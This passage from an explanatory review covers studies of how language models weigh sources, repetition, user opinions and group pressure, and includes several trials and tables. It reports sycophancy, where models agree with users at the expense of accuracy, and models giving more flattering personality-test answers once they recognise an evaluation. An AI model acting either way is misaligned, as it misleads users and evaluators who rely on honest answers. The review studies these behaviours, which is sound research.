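| Table shown twice | 30.0 points | 33.9 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same person. The models still preferred the government's version when two users shared a single copy of the table. A second copy changed the preference by roughly 28 to 30 points, and a second user by roughly 4 to 6. Most models even preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a source.

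Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to be influenced by simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order. They got better results by combining an instruction to consider credibility with further training, in which a small model, Gemma 3 4B, was trained to give the same answers with repeated tables as it had given without them. When a government source was compared with a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government. The effect of repetition is therefore at least partly separable from the preference for government sources.

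The test forced the models to pick an answer without reasoning first, so it may exaggerate habits that a longer reply would correct. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, seven of the models gave it a probability below 3 per cent, even when there were no sources to choose between. But the order of preference stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models. None of the models was among the most capable available in 2026, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

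### Could repetition be evidence?

Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it before. The comparison suggests that being swayed by repetition is an error, but repetition can be informative if the speaker could have got the statement wrong the second time.

Suppose a clerk has a 10 per cent chance of believing the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Each time he writes his answer down, he also has a 10 per cent chance of writing the opposite of what he believes. The probability that he writes NO once is 0.82 if NO is correct and 0.18 if it isn't, so the log-odds that NO is correct should rise by 1.5. The probabilities that he writes NO twice are 0.73 and 0.09, so the log-odds should rise by 2.1. The second note adds 0.6 because it makes a slip of the pen less likely, but it does nothing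 to rule out a false belief.

A second clerk who checked the matter independently and also wrote NO would add another 1.5. His note would add more than a repeated answer from the first clerk because he is unlikely to share the first clerk's false belief, and a photocopy of the first note would add nothing.

The models in Schuster and colleagues' tests gave more weight to a second copy of a table from the same user than to a second user who shared that table. On any plausible view of how people make mistakes, the second user should count for at least as much as the second copy. The repeated tables were exact duplicates, so the repetition gave no reason to trust them more. Two users who share one table may not have checked it independently, so it is reasonable to give the second user little weight, but that does not justify giving the second copy more.

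Repetition can also be informative when many people choose what to repeat. If careful editors pass on true claims more often than false ones, a claim that appears in 50 reference books is more likely to be true than one that appears in two. A model trained on such books would benefit from giving weight to frequency. The same habit would mislead it when a search tool returns one web page twice, or when someone publishes the same false story on 50 sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, warned of this kind of repeated disinformation in 2024, and Schuster and colleagues cite the warning as a reason for concern.

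*Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, among the models it tested, only the newer ones became more likely to accept evidence when it was repeated. Newer models therefore aren't necessarily less sensitive to repetition.

### What convinces a model

Earlier work had suggested that signs of credibility have little effect on models' answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models two paragraphs at a time, one supporting each answer, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with. They then edited the paragraphs to see which changes made models more likely to give the answer a paragraph supported.

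Adding scientific references or a more objective tone either had no effect or made a paragraph less convincing. Making the text look more relevant made it much more convincing, even when the edit only added an opening line saying that the text was about the question. That line would hardly sway a person who was judging credibility, but it might sway a model that matches the words of a question to the words of a text.

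However, Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied text and left out the web addresses, so the models could not use what they knew about which sites are reliable. Their result is about style and relevance, and it doesn't show that models ignore where a text comes from.

Later studies that named the sources found large effects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning, attributed to different publishers. They also used real news articles about 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of the left, centre and right. Swapping the publishers' names between these articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose.

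Khan and colleagues had asked models which article met higher journalistic standards, so a model might favour publishers whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in its training text. To test this simple shortcut, they also counted how often each publisher's name appeared near the phrase in ten large collections of text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared near the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high. If the models were using a shortcut, it was a more complicated one, perhaps based on what writers say about each publisher.

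### Using whatever the prompt supplies

Someone who pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks when the rent is due wants the date in the lease. In instruction training, the example reply would contain that date. In preference training, a rater would mark down a reply that ignored the lease and explained when rent is usually due. After many such examples, a model may treat anything in a prompt as material for its answer.

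People make a similar assumption in conversation, because speakers rarely mention things that are irrelevant to their question. The line about the nine experts has no obvious purpose in the bank prompt except to affect the answer, so a model may infer that the user wants it taken into account.

This inference can lead to the same NO in two ways. A model might infer that a user who bothered to ask nine experts probably chose them well, which makes their answer better evidence about the bank. Or it might answer NO because the user seems to want that answer. Only the second is compliance, and it would produce the same NO even if the nine were known to be wrong.

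If compliance explained a source's effect, a clear instruction to disregard the source should remove most of that effect. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, the models' preferences either hardly changed or grew stronger. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) told models choosing products for shoppers that a shop's web address had no relation to the product's price. This changed the preferred shop's share of choices by less than 1.5 percentage points. Together with Schuster and colleagues' warning about repetition, these results suggest that preferences between sources do not come mainly from a tendency to use what the user supplies.

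These results don't rule compliance out, because models may just be bad at disregarding things. Song and colleagues had more success when they told the models that the *other* shop usually had low prices, which cut the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points. Models also respond well to instructions about what to look for. In another of Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent of the time when told to prioritize price. Compliance could matter more with a line like the one about the nine experts, which has no function except to report an answer, but none of these tests used such a line.

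### Sycophancy and justified agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's own answer in a prompt at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants and traced it partly to preference training. In the human comparisons that developers use for this training, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and the models that stand in for them in training sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

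A model that changes its answer in response to a user isn't necessarily being sycophantic, since the user may know something the model doesn't. If a woman says she thinks her neighbour's party will be cancelled, a sensible listener should think cancellation more likely. Many studies counted changed answers without separating this kind of update from flattery. Checking whether the new answers are wrong helps, but only for questions with a known answer.

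In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by changing who held the opinion. They asked models how a negotiation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a certain country would find some behaviour acceptable. Each model gave a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion attributed to someone with a common first name, and with the same opinion introduced by "I believe". If the model treats the opinion only as evidence, and the user is no better informed than the stranger, the last two answers should be the same. The researchers count any further shift towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

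| Model | Shift in log-odds when someone else holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All the further shifts are statistically significant, but only Mistral and GPT-4o mini moved significantly towards a third party's opinion. The two Llama models moved towards the user's opinion but not significantly towards a third party's. For a model that starts at 50 per cent, a shift of 0.62 means 65 per cent and a shift of 0.08 means 52 per cent. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion, so comparing only its first and last answers would have greatly overstated its sycophancy.

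The comparison can overstate or understate sycophancy. A user who asks about a negotiation may have been part of it, and then her opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's. A user who mentions only one person's opinion may be hinting that she shares it, as Atwell and colleagues expected, so some of the shift towards the stranger may be sycophancy too.

Their second measure tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50 per cent chance of success, and estimates that a friendly opening would occur in 60 per cent of successful negotiations and 20 per cent of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to 75 per cent once it is told that the opening was friendly. If its estimate rises to 85 per cent, and to 90 per cent when the user predicts success, the user's opinion has increased its error. If the estimates are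 instead 65 and 74 per cent, the user's opinion has brought the model closer to the right figure by accident. Atwell and colleagues found that mentioning the user's opinion usually increased the error of models that had adjusted their estimates too much and reduced the error of those that had adjusted them too little.

But the 75 per cent leaves out the user's opinion. If she was in the room and knows how the talks were going, the right answer given everything in the prompt is higher, and the measure would count that answer as an error. The measure can therefore show that an opinion moved a model away from what the other evidence implies, but not that the opinion deserved no weight.

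Training can reduce agreement with the user without making a model less suggestible in general. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The model largely stopped favouring the user, and the extra shift towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But it began to move towards strangers' opinions too, with that shift rising from −0.04 to 0.66.

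### Trust assigned by rule

AI companies also write rules about whose instructions a model should follow. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the developer who builds a service, and the developer's instructions above the user's. By default, instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output have no authority. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 uses a similar but less rigid order, with the most trust given to Anthropic, then to the operators who build services on Claude, then to users. Claude is supposed to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not as commands.

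These rankings mainly cover whose instructions the model should follow, not whose claims are likely to be true. Suppose the system prompt for a shop's chatbot gives the closing time as six. At half past six on a Thursday, a customer tells the chatbot that she is outside and the lights are on. The shop's online calendar lists late opening until eight on Thursdays. The calendar has no authority over how the chatbot behaves, but it is probably the best source for tonight's closing time. A model that used the ranking to decide which claim to believe would therefore probably give the customer the wrong answer.

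A rule can also be about facts. The shop might tell its chatbot to believe the product database whenever a customer disputes a listed price. A model that follows this rule is obeying the shop and relying on the database, but the rule alone doesn't give it any belief about how accurate the database is. On the risk-assessment view, the model doesn't yet trust the database.

A new pharmacist is in a similar position when her hospital tells her to use its list of doses instead of her textbook. She may know nothing about how the hospital compiled the list. Like Keren's trustor, she sets her own judgement aside, but she does so because the hospital has authority over her work. She seems to trust the hospital, or merely obey it, rather than trust the list.

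Her behaviour when the list is plainly wrong would tell us more. If it gives a dose in grams that should be in milligrams, someone who only obeys will enter it anyway. Someone who trusts the list, on Nguyen's account, accepts its ordinary entries without questioning them but stops at this one. Researchers could test a model similarly by listing a refrigerator at 40 pence in the database. They would need to check that the model had no other instruction to report suspicious prices, because with such an instruction, stopping would also be obedience.

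Obeying and trusting can also coincide. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement about what it reads, for example by relying on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and by being sceptical of unreliable websites. To follow that instruction, a model needs some way of telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. If it succeeds, it obeys its developer by trusting, in the risk-assessment sense.

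### When a shortcut tracks accuracy

A shortcut that favours accurate sources often enough can resemble a crude implicit reliability model. Song and colleagues produced such a shortcut by inventing pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and training three small models to pick the product that better met a shopper's request. In one version of the training, the better product carried Kelto's name 80 per cent of the time. When the models then chose between products that met the request equally well, they picked the favoured shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time, up from about 50 per cent before training. When the better product had carried the shop's name only 20 per cent of the time in training, they picked that shop 25 to 29 per cent of the time.

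The researchers call this a shortcut because the model goes by the name instead of examining the product. But the preference came from the shop's record and followed that record in both directions. If a buyer had dealt with Kelto 5,000 times, found its product better four times out of five, and then favoured it when two products looked the same, we would say she had learned to trust it, even if she couldn't state the figure. Using a shop's record to break a tie isn't clearly a mistake either, since the shop may be better in ways the description leaves out.

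Other results also suggest that models do more than react to famous names. In Khan and colleagues' study, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for health papers and 19 per cent of the time for computer vision papers. A fixed preference for the journal would have produced the same figure for both. The preferences match each source's expertise, as they would if they came from a model of source reliability.

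The first evidence against treating the preference as a learned shortcut is that it can persist when the models have better information. A shop's record should matter less once a buyer can see what she needs to know about a product. Song and colleagues tested this with real shops and products whose descriptions left out the price. The models often justified their choice by saying that the preferred shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, the preference shrank in all five models, as expected if they had been using the shop's name to judge the price. But Qwen 3.5 27B still chose the preferred shop about 94 per cent of the time, down from 96. In ordinary searches, 12 models chose between two items, one of which met one fewer requirement. They chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better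 one came from a source the model tended to avoid, compared with 19 per cent when both sources were neutral.

A defender could answer that a description never covers everything, and that a good shop might make up for a missing feature. Changes in preference with wording are harder to explain. Khan and colleagues found that models often judged a source differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year, although both carry the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano also preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was identified by its handle on X, though the model may not have recognized the handle. Herrmann and Levinstein meant their coherence requirement to exclude states that depend on wording in this way.

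How much this matters depends on what we mean by "estimate". If it means any state that training has tuned to a source's accuracy, the models that learned to prefer Kelto have one. If an estimate must also respond to new information about the source, their preference may not qualify. One could test this by telling such a model that Kelto has changed owners and that its last 20 products were all worse than Varnis's. A model with an estimate in this second sense should start to prefer Varnis, while one with only a shortcut should keep choosing Kelto until someone retrains it.

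## Conformity without a wish for approval

Bajaj and Tiganj list reliability estimates, shortcuts and compliance as the possible explanations because they assume that models don't want approval. Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Normative influence works through a wish for acceptance or a fear of rejection.
2. Language models have no such wish or fear.
3. Therefore, when a model conforms, the influence on it isn't normative.

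It is tempting to add two more:

4. All social influence is either normative or informational.
5. Therefore, a model that conforms is taking the others' answers as evidence, which means that it trusts them.

The first three steps form a valid argument, whether or not the premises are true. The extra steps fail because Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two influences on people, and a program can follow others for reasons that fit neither. A model might answer NO to the bank question because of a learned shortcut, without estimating anyone's accuracy or trying to be liked. It might also answer NO because the user seems to want that answer, without treating the experts' answer as evidence about the bank. Ruling out a wish for approval therefore leaves shortcuts and compliance as possible explanations. Even if we could exclude those too, taking an answer as evidence doesn't always involve trust,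 since a detective can learn something from a suspect's slip without trusting the suspect.

A system's inability to feel embarrassment doesn't show that it can't trust anyone. Trust concerns what we rely on other people for, and a man who has never cared how he looks to others, and so is never embarrassed, can still take his pharmacist's word about a dose. Baier's and Holton's accounts require that the trustor can feel betrayed, but no account of trust requires the capacity for embarrassment.

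The premise about normative influence is also open to question, because psychologists don't all define it by a wish for approval. *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task*, a study of brain activity, describes it as people wanting the group's approval and perhaps going along with the group while privately keeping their original views. *Majority rules*, a review of how people use majority opinion, instead defines normative conformity by its function of winning acceptance by a group, and informational conformity by its function of forming accurate beliefs. Something can have a function without anyone wanting the result, as when a baby's smile makes adults want to look after the baby long before the baby could have that in mind. On the functional definition, a model could conform normatively without wanting approval, as long as something in it serves to win approval.

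### Agreement that pays

Conformity can also arise when agreement is useful in itself. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), copies of a language model played a naming game. In each round, two copies, drawn from a population of 24, each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both scored 100 points, and if they didn't, both lost 50. The prompt listed the results of a copy's last five games and instructed it to score as many points as possible, but didn't mention the wider population.

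With each of the four models tested, the whole population ended up using the same letter. Three of the models got there within about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. In a simpler version with two letters, Llama 3.1 70B kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match in its first game and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch.

No letter is the right answer, so a partner's choice can't be evidence that a letter is correct. It is evidence of what the next partner may choose, which matters only because matching is rewarded. Drivers in Britain keep left for a similar reason, whether or not they care what other drivers think of them.

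Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used a different letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population before all the others switched. Each of the others was only choosing the letter most likely to match, but an observer who saw only the switch might think they had given in to pressure.

The aim of scoring points came from the prompt, so these models were also following instructions. A model could equally be prompted to make its colleagues like it. If the model then agreed with them, it would be pursuing approval, at least as a goal of the role it was playing. The premise that models have no wish for approval is therefore plausible only if it excludes wishes that a prompt supplies.

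### A vote on fruit

Bito and colleagues tested whether models respond to social stakes when nothing in the prompt tells them to seek approval. In a meeting to choose between an apple and a banana, the model learned that several colleagues favoured the fruit it didn't prefer. The researchers varied a single sentence, which said either that the ballot was named, so the other members would see each vote, or that it was secret. Other pairs of sentences concerned a performance review, the future of the team, and what the colleagues knew about the room.

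| Change in the prompt | Models that sided with their colleagues more often |
|---|---|
| Named ballot instead of a secret one | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Vote counts in the performance review instead of not counting (named ballot) | The same four and GPT-5.1 |
| Colleagues are regular team members instead of temporary ones (named ballot) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5.1 |
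| Colleagues have studied the room's wall colour and lighting instead of not having seen it | All except Llama 3.1 8B |

Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes. The comparison between named and secret ballots is the most useful because it helps rule out other reasons a model might have for siding with its colleagues. For example, a model might let the majority have its fruit to be polite, but that would be just as polite in a secret ballot, so politeness can't explain why four models conformed more when the ballot was named.

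These results call for caution, partly because the "private preference" comes from the prompt. A student in Asch's experiment who named the wrong line was contradicting what he saw. A model that is told it prefers apples and then votes for the banana isn't giving up an opinion it already had. It may just be giving one sentence of the prompt more weight than another. The assigned preference is the same in both ballots, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it does mean that the result is about how models play a role.

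The number of repetitions is also misleading. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but they set the temperature to 0 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5. At that setting, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The researchers also swapped the two fruits and averaged the results, so the 120 runs amount to little more than two independent observations.

A temperature of 0 can also make a small effect look very large. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's probability of voting with its colleagues is 0.48 in a secret ballot and 0.52 in a named one. In 120 votes of each kind, we would expect it to side with them about 58 times in secret and 62 times when named. At temperature 0, it would side with them in none of the secret votes and all of the named ones. Bito and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for the two Llama models, which would change the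 same probabilities to about 0.31 and 0.69. The experiment can therefore show the direction of an effect better than its size.

Llama 3.1 70B already sided with its colleagues every time in the named ballot, so a performance review couldn't make it conform more. The researchers still count it among the five models that responded to the review. They compared a prompt saying that the vote would count in the review with one saying that it wouldn't, so any difference for this model must mean that it conformed less when told the vote wouldn't count. Telling a model that something doesn't matter may affect it as much as telling it that something does.

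The main difficulty is that the added sentence may work as a cue. Nothing in the prompt indicates that anyone will mind if agent_00 votes for the apple, so the model has to supply the connection between a public vote and going along with the others. Its training text contains many meetings in which people do that, so the model could predict that a person in agent_00's position would conform without itself wanting to be accepted. To test this, researchers could add to the prompt that the performance review rewards people who stick to their own opinions. A model playing someone who wants a good review should then conform less, while a model that has only learned to associate reviews with conformity should still conform more.

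Two further experiments in the study suggest that models pick up on such cues. In one, the prompt included a record of past meetings in which colleagues had repeatedly backed agent_57. Four of the six models followed agent_57's opinion on the fruit more often than the opinion of someone who wasn't in the record. They may have been responding to social standing, or they may have inferred that agent_57 has good judgement. In the other, the prompt added that agent_57 wore a green shirt, and a different colleague then gave an opinion. Three models followed this colleague more often when he wore green than when he wore yellow, one followed him less often, and two never followed him. A green shirt is not evidence about the fruit, and disagreeing with someone who wears one has no social consequences. The result is too mixed to show much, but a learned association explains it better than evidence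 or a wish for approval does.

Bito and colleagues also compared the two kinds of influence inside one of the models, but that analysis is preliminary. Their voting results give us a reason to doubt Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's claim that social pressure has no meaningful analog in a language model, because at least some models behave differently when the prompt describes such pressure. This is compatible with the premise that models don't want approval, since a model can respond to a description of social pressure without feeling any.

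### Other uses of the word "normative"

Some researchers call influence normative when a model gives other people's judgements more weight than they deserve as evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured this with an information cascade, an economics experiment in which people decide one after another, each seeing a private clue and the earlier decisions.

The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on three versions of this task. As a doctor, the model chose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. It saw a private clue, a symptom that pointed to the right disease 66.7 per cent of the time, and diagnoses from one to three other clinicians, who were each right equally often. As a lawyer, it predicted whether a case would end in acquittal or conviction, with clues and colleagues that were right 55 per cent of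 the time. As an investment analyst, it had clues and colleagues that were right 70 per cent of the time. The prompt described each colleague as a human or an AI. Each model completed 52 trials of each task three times, reasoning step by step before giving an answer and a confidence level.

For the most part, the models treated the information as evidence. When the combined clues made one diagnosis 67 per cent likely, their average confidence in it was 65.5 per cent, and when the clues made it 89 per cent likely, their confidence was 86.3 per cent. To find out how much each source contributed, the researchers fitted this formula:

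log-odds = c + w(P) × P + w(H) × H + w(A) × A

P, H and A are the evidence from the private clue, the human colleagues and the AI colleagues, and c is a constant. The evidence is scaled so that a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule gives each source a weight w of 1. The weights for human and AI colleagues were almost identical, so the table combines them. The last column shows how accurate the colleagues would have to be to justify their weight.

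| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight of the private clue | Weight of colleagues | Accuracy that would justify the colleagues' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |

In the legal task, the models gave their colleagues too much weight, nearly twice as much as they gave their own equally accurate clue. When the evidence was evenly balanced, they sided with their own clue 40 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent in the medical task and 61 per cent in the investment task. The study concludes that high uncertainty makes models rely on the crowd in a "normative-like" way, as people are thought to do when they can't work something out themselves.

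However, a weight of 1.55 means only that the models treated colleagues who were right 55 per cent of the time as if they were right 58 per cent of the time. In the other tasks, where colleagues were more accurate, the models treated them as less accurate than they were. Both results could occur if the models only partly used the stated figures and otherwise relied on a general idea of how good professionals are. Guo and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in small models, which hardly adjusted to a source's stated accuracy.

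Each level of uncertainty also had its own scenario, so the models may have relied on their colleagues because the information was poor, or because they treat lawyers' opinions as a better guide to a verdict than a clue such as a lack of direct evidence. Running the legal task at 70 per cent accuracy and the investment task at 55 per cent would help separate these explanations.

The study varied how accurate the colleagues were, not what they would think of the model. Overrating a colleague's judgement is a mistake about evidence, and someone can make it without caring about the colleague's approval. The study does not establish the cause of the conformity. The models may be reproducing patterns in human text without any social motive, which would fit the equal weight they gave to humans and AIs. Or training on human feedback may have taught them that agreeing with the majority is a safe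 way to earn a reward.

A third usage, in research on how models choose words, treats conformity as normative when a model adopts an answer that it never gives on its own. Asch's subjects almost never picked the wrong line when alone, so this is a natural way to look for pressure, but strong evidence can also make a model give an answer that it would otherwise almost never give. A model that gives an answer with a probability of 0.001 would probably never give it in a hundred attempts. If nine experts raise the answer's log-odds by 7.97, as they did on average for Llama 3.3 70B in Bajaj and Tiganj's study, the probability rises to 0.74. The same shift could come from an estimate of the experts' accuracy, a shortcut or a wish to fit in.

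These differences matter when researchers say that models do or don't show normative conformity. A model could respond to a named ballot and still weigh its colleagues' evidence perfectly in the legal task, or do the reverse.

### Separating the two influences in people

Psychologists also have trouble separating these influences in people. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* suggests that even Asch's subjects, the standard example of yielding to social pressure, went along with the majority mainly because they took its answers as evidence.

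Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, measured the two influences separately in one task. Their 60 participants watched a series of dots appear on a screen, marked where the first one had been, and rated their confidence. They then saw a partner's estimate, and either the participant or the partner could revise, alternating from trial to trial. Participants believed that two of their four partners were human and two were computers, but all four were simulated. One partner of each kind moved a long way towards the participant's estimates, while the other hardly moved.

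If people revise their answers to be more accurate, they should move further towards a partner's answer when they are less confident. Participants did this with both human and computer partners. They also moved further towards a human partner who had just moved towards them, as if returning a favour, but this effect was not detectable with computer partners. Participants didn't rate the flexible human partner as more accurate than the stubborn one, so a judgement about reliability doesn't easily explain why they moved further towards the flexible one. They rated their own performance lower when their partner was stubborn, which should have made them rely on that partner more, but they relied on the partner less.

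Mahmoodi and colleagues call this returning of favours normative, which adds another meaning to the word. A person might return a favour because it seems fair, without hoping to be liked. Still, their design improves on a single count of changed answers because it measures each influence separately. It also uses a computer partner as a control, which is useful because a computer can supply information but shouldn't prompt any courtesy.

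The same control is harder to use with language models. If models wanted approval the way people do, we might expect them to defer more to humans than to AIs, and the models in the information cascade did not. But those models were playing an AI clinician, an AI lawyer and an AI analyst, so if they were trying to fit in with their own kind, they would have wanted approval from their AI colleagues.

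Mahmoodi and colleagues also point out that people who change their ratings of how attractive a face is after seeing other people's ratings may be giving in to pressure, or may be unsure what they think and using the others' ratings to work it out. So asking a question without a correct answer doesn't rule out informational influence. In the vote on fruit, colleagues who all favour the banana may be some guide to what will look good in the room, and five of the six models did follow the colleagues more when those colleagues had studied this.

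### Is training reward a counterpart of wanting approval?

Preference training favours the replies that people like, so human approval partly explains how a model behaves. The question is whether this training gives the model anything like a wish for approval.

Preference training by itself shows only that approval shaped a model's habits. Suppose a waiter got better tips when he smiled, and now smiles at everyone out of habit, including customers who have already paid. Tips explain his habit, but he isn't smiling to get them. If he smiles more at customers who look generous, his behaviour depends on whether a tip is likely. If he also starts learning customers' names when smiling stops working, it is reasonable to say that he wants tips. To show that a model has something closer to a wish for approval, we would similarly have to show that its behaviour depends on whether approval is at stake,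 and ideally that it finds new ways of getting it.

Defining normative conformity by its function removes the requirement that a model wish for approval. If training strengthened a model's habit of agreeing because people approved of agreement, the habit may serve to win approval even if the model wants nothing. The argument that models can't show normative conformity because they have no such wish would then fail.

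The raters in preference training stand in for the user, so the training should most directly encourage sycophancy toward users. The nine experts in the bank prompt have never rewarded the model, and neither have agent_00's colleagues. Training can explain why models side with them only if a habit of pleasing users extends to people whom the user only mentions.

Older evidence shows that models' answers can depend on whether someone seems to be judging them. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. With one question at a time, GPT-4 scored 3.64 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.87 for neuroticism. With 20 at a time, it scored 4.41 and 2.02. Across the five traits, its answers moved towards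 the socially desirable end by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. Going from one question to ten had a similar effect on Llama 3 (0.98) but a much smaller one on Claude 3 Haiku (0.29) and Llama 2 (0.18).

Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised that they were taking a personality test. After seeing only five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality test more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, its answers became more flattering even with a single question. Rewording the questions or changing their order made little difference. A tendency to agree with every statement explains only part of the effect, which shrank by about half when the researchers reversed the items so that agreeing meant having less of a trait.

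This looks more like the waiter who smiles at generous customers than the one who smiles at everyone. *The Personality Trap* (2026) takes the finding to mean that personality tests partly measure how a model responds to being evaluated, not only its stable traits. But the questionnaire doesn't mention anyone whose approval the model could win. A model might have learned that people tend to give flattering answers on personality tests, and do the same whenever it recognises such a test.

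We don't know where the habit comes from. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, said he thought that the behaviour had appeared in the models' training text and that training on human feedback had then reinforced it. He said nobody had trained them to answer personality surveys this way. His colleague Aadesh Salecha said it was hard to trace the effect to a particular stage of training. If it comes mainly from the text, the models are imitating people who wanted to look good, and the reward for approval isn't the main cause.

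In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, including embarrassment and shame, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it. They compared the model's internal activity across these stories and found a typical pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was answering and see what changed.

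Strengthening the patterns for happy, loving or calm made Claude more sycophantic when a user challenged its answers. Weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Strengthening the pattern for fear also made it harsher but had mixed effects on sycophancy. If Claude gave in to users because of something like a fear of disapproval, we might expect strengthening the fear pattern to make it give in more. The results fit better with something like excessive warmth. However, fear of disapproval is only one kind of fear, and the patterns for embarrassment and shame would match it more closely.

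The study also compared Claude before and after its assistant training. When a user called it the wisest AI they had ever met, the earlier version said it was flattered. The finished version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable, and its internal activity had moved away from "jubilant" and towards "uneasy". So assistant training didn't simply make this model happier about approval, though the model could still have learned this response because people approve of modesty. Across a wider set of prompts, the emotion patterns were active in largely similar ways in both versions. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model probably acquired most of them in its first stage of training, from text written by people.

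The researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything. The patterns apply equally to the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and they follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words rather than one character's lasting mood. But the researchers describe Claude as having "functional emotions" because the patterns affect what it does.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think this goes too far. For as long as it lasts, fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up her decisions and prepares her to act. They see no such lasting change in Claude, whose emotion patterns affect its output much as any other part of the context does. They think Claude has learned to represent concepts of emotions. They would accept that a model had emotions if its processing changed in these ways, even if it had no body or conscious feeling. Sofroniew and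 colleagues had already argued that a lasting state may be the wrong thing to look for, because a language model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation whenever it needs them.

If Goldenberg and Gross are right, models could conform more in a named ballot even if they don't experience embarrassment. To write about a man who votes with his colleagues because he is afraid of looking foolish, a novelist needs to know what embarrassment does to people, but she doesn't have to feel it. A model that represents those effects in a similar way could conform for the same reason, without wanting anyone's approval.

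## What tests of conformity measure

Most of the evidence on whether language models conform comes from counting how often a model's answer matches a group's. In a typical prompt from *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), seven earlier participants have all given the same wrong answer to a four-option question. The model may reply only with a letter, and it counts as conforming if it gives the same letter they did.

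Such a count includes errors that the model would have made anyway, as happened in Bajaj and Tiganj's study. Some official answers are also debatable, so a model that switches to the group's answer may have improved. Bajaj and Tiganj warn that the official answers to their moral questions are judgements. The order of the options matters too, because a model that tends to pick C when unsure will seem to follow any group that picks C. Finally, a forced choice rules out a sensible reply such as "I think the answer is B, but I'd like to check, because seven people disagree with me."

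### Right answers that turn wrong

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To account for the models' own errors, the researchers first asked each question without a group and kept only the factual questions that the model got right. They also counted separately the cases where the model switched to a wrong answer other than the group's, which shows that the group affected the model but not that the model conformed. There were many such cases on two of the four factual datasets.

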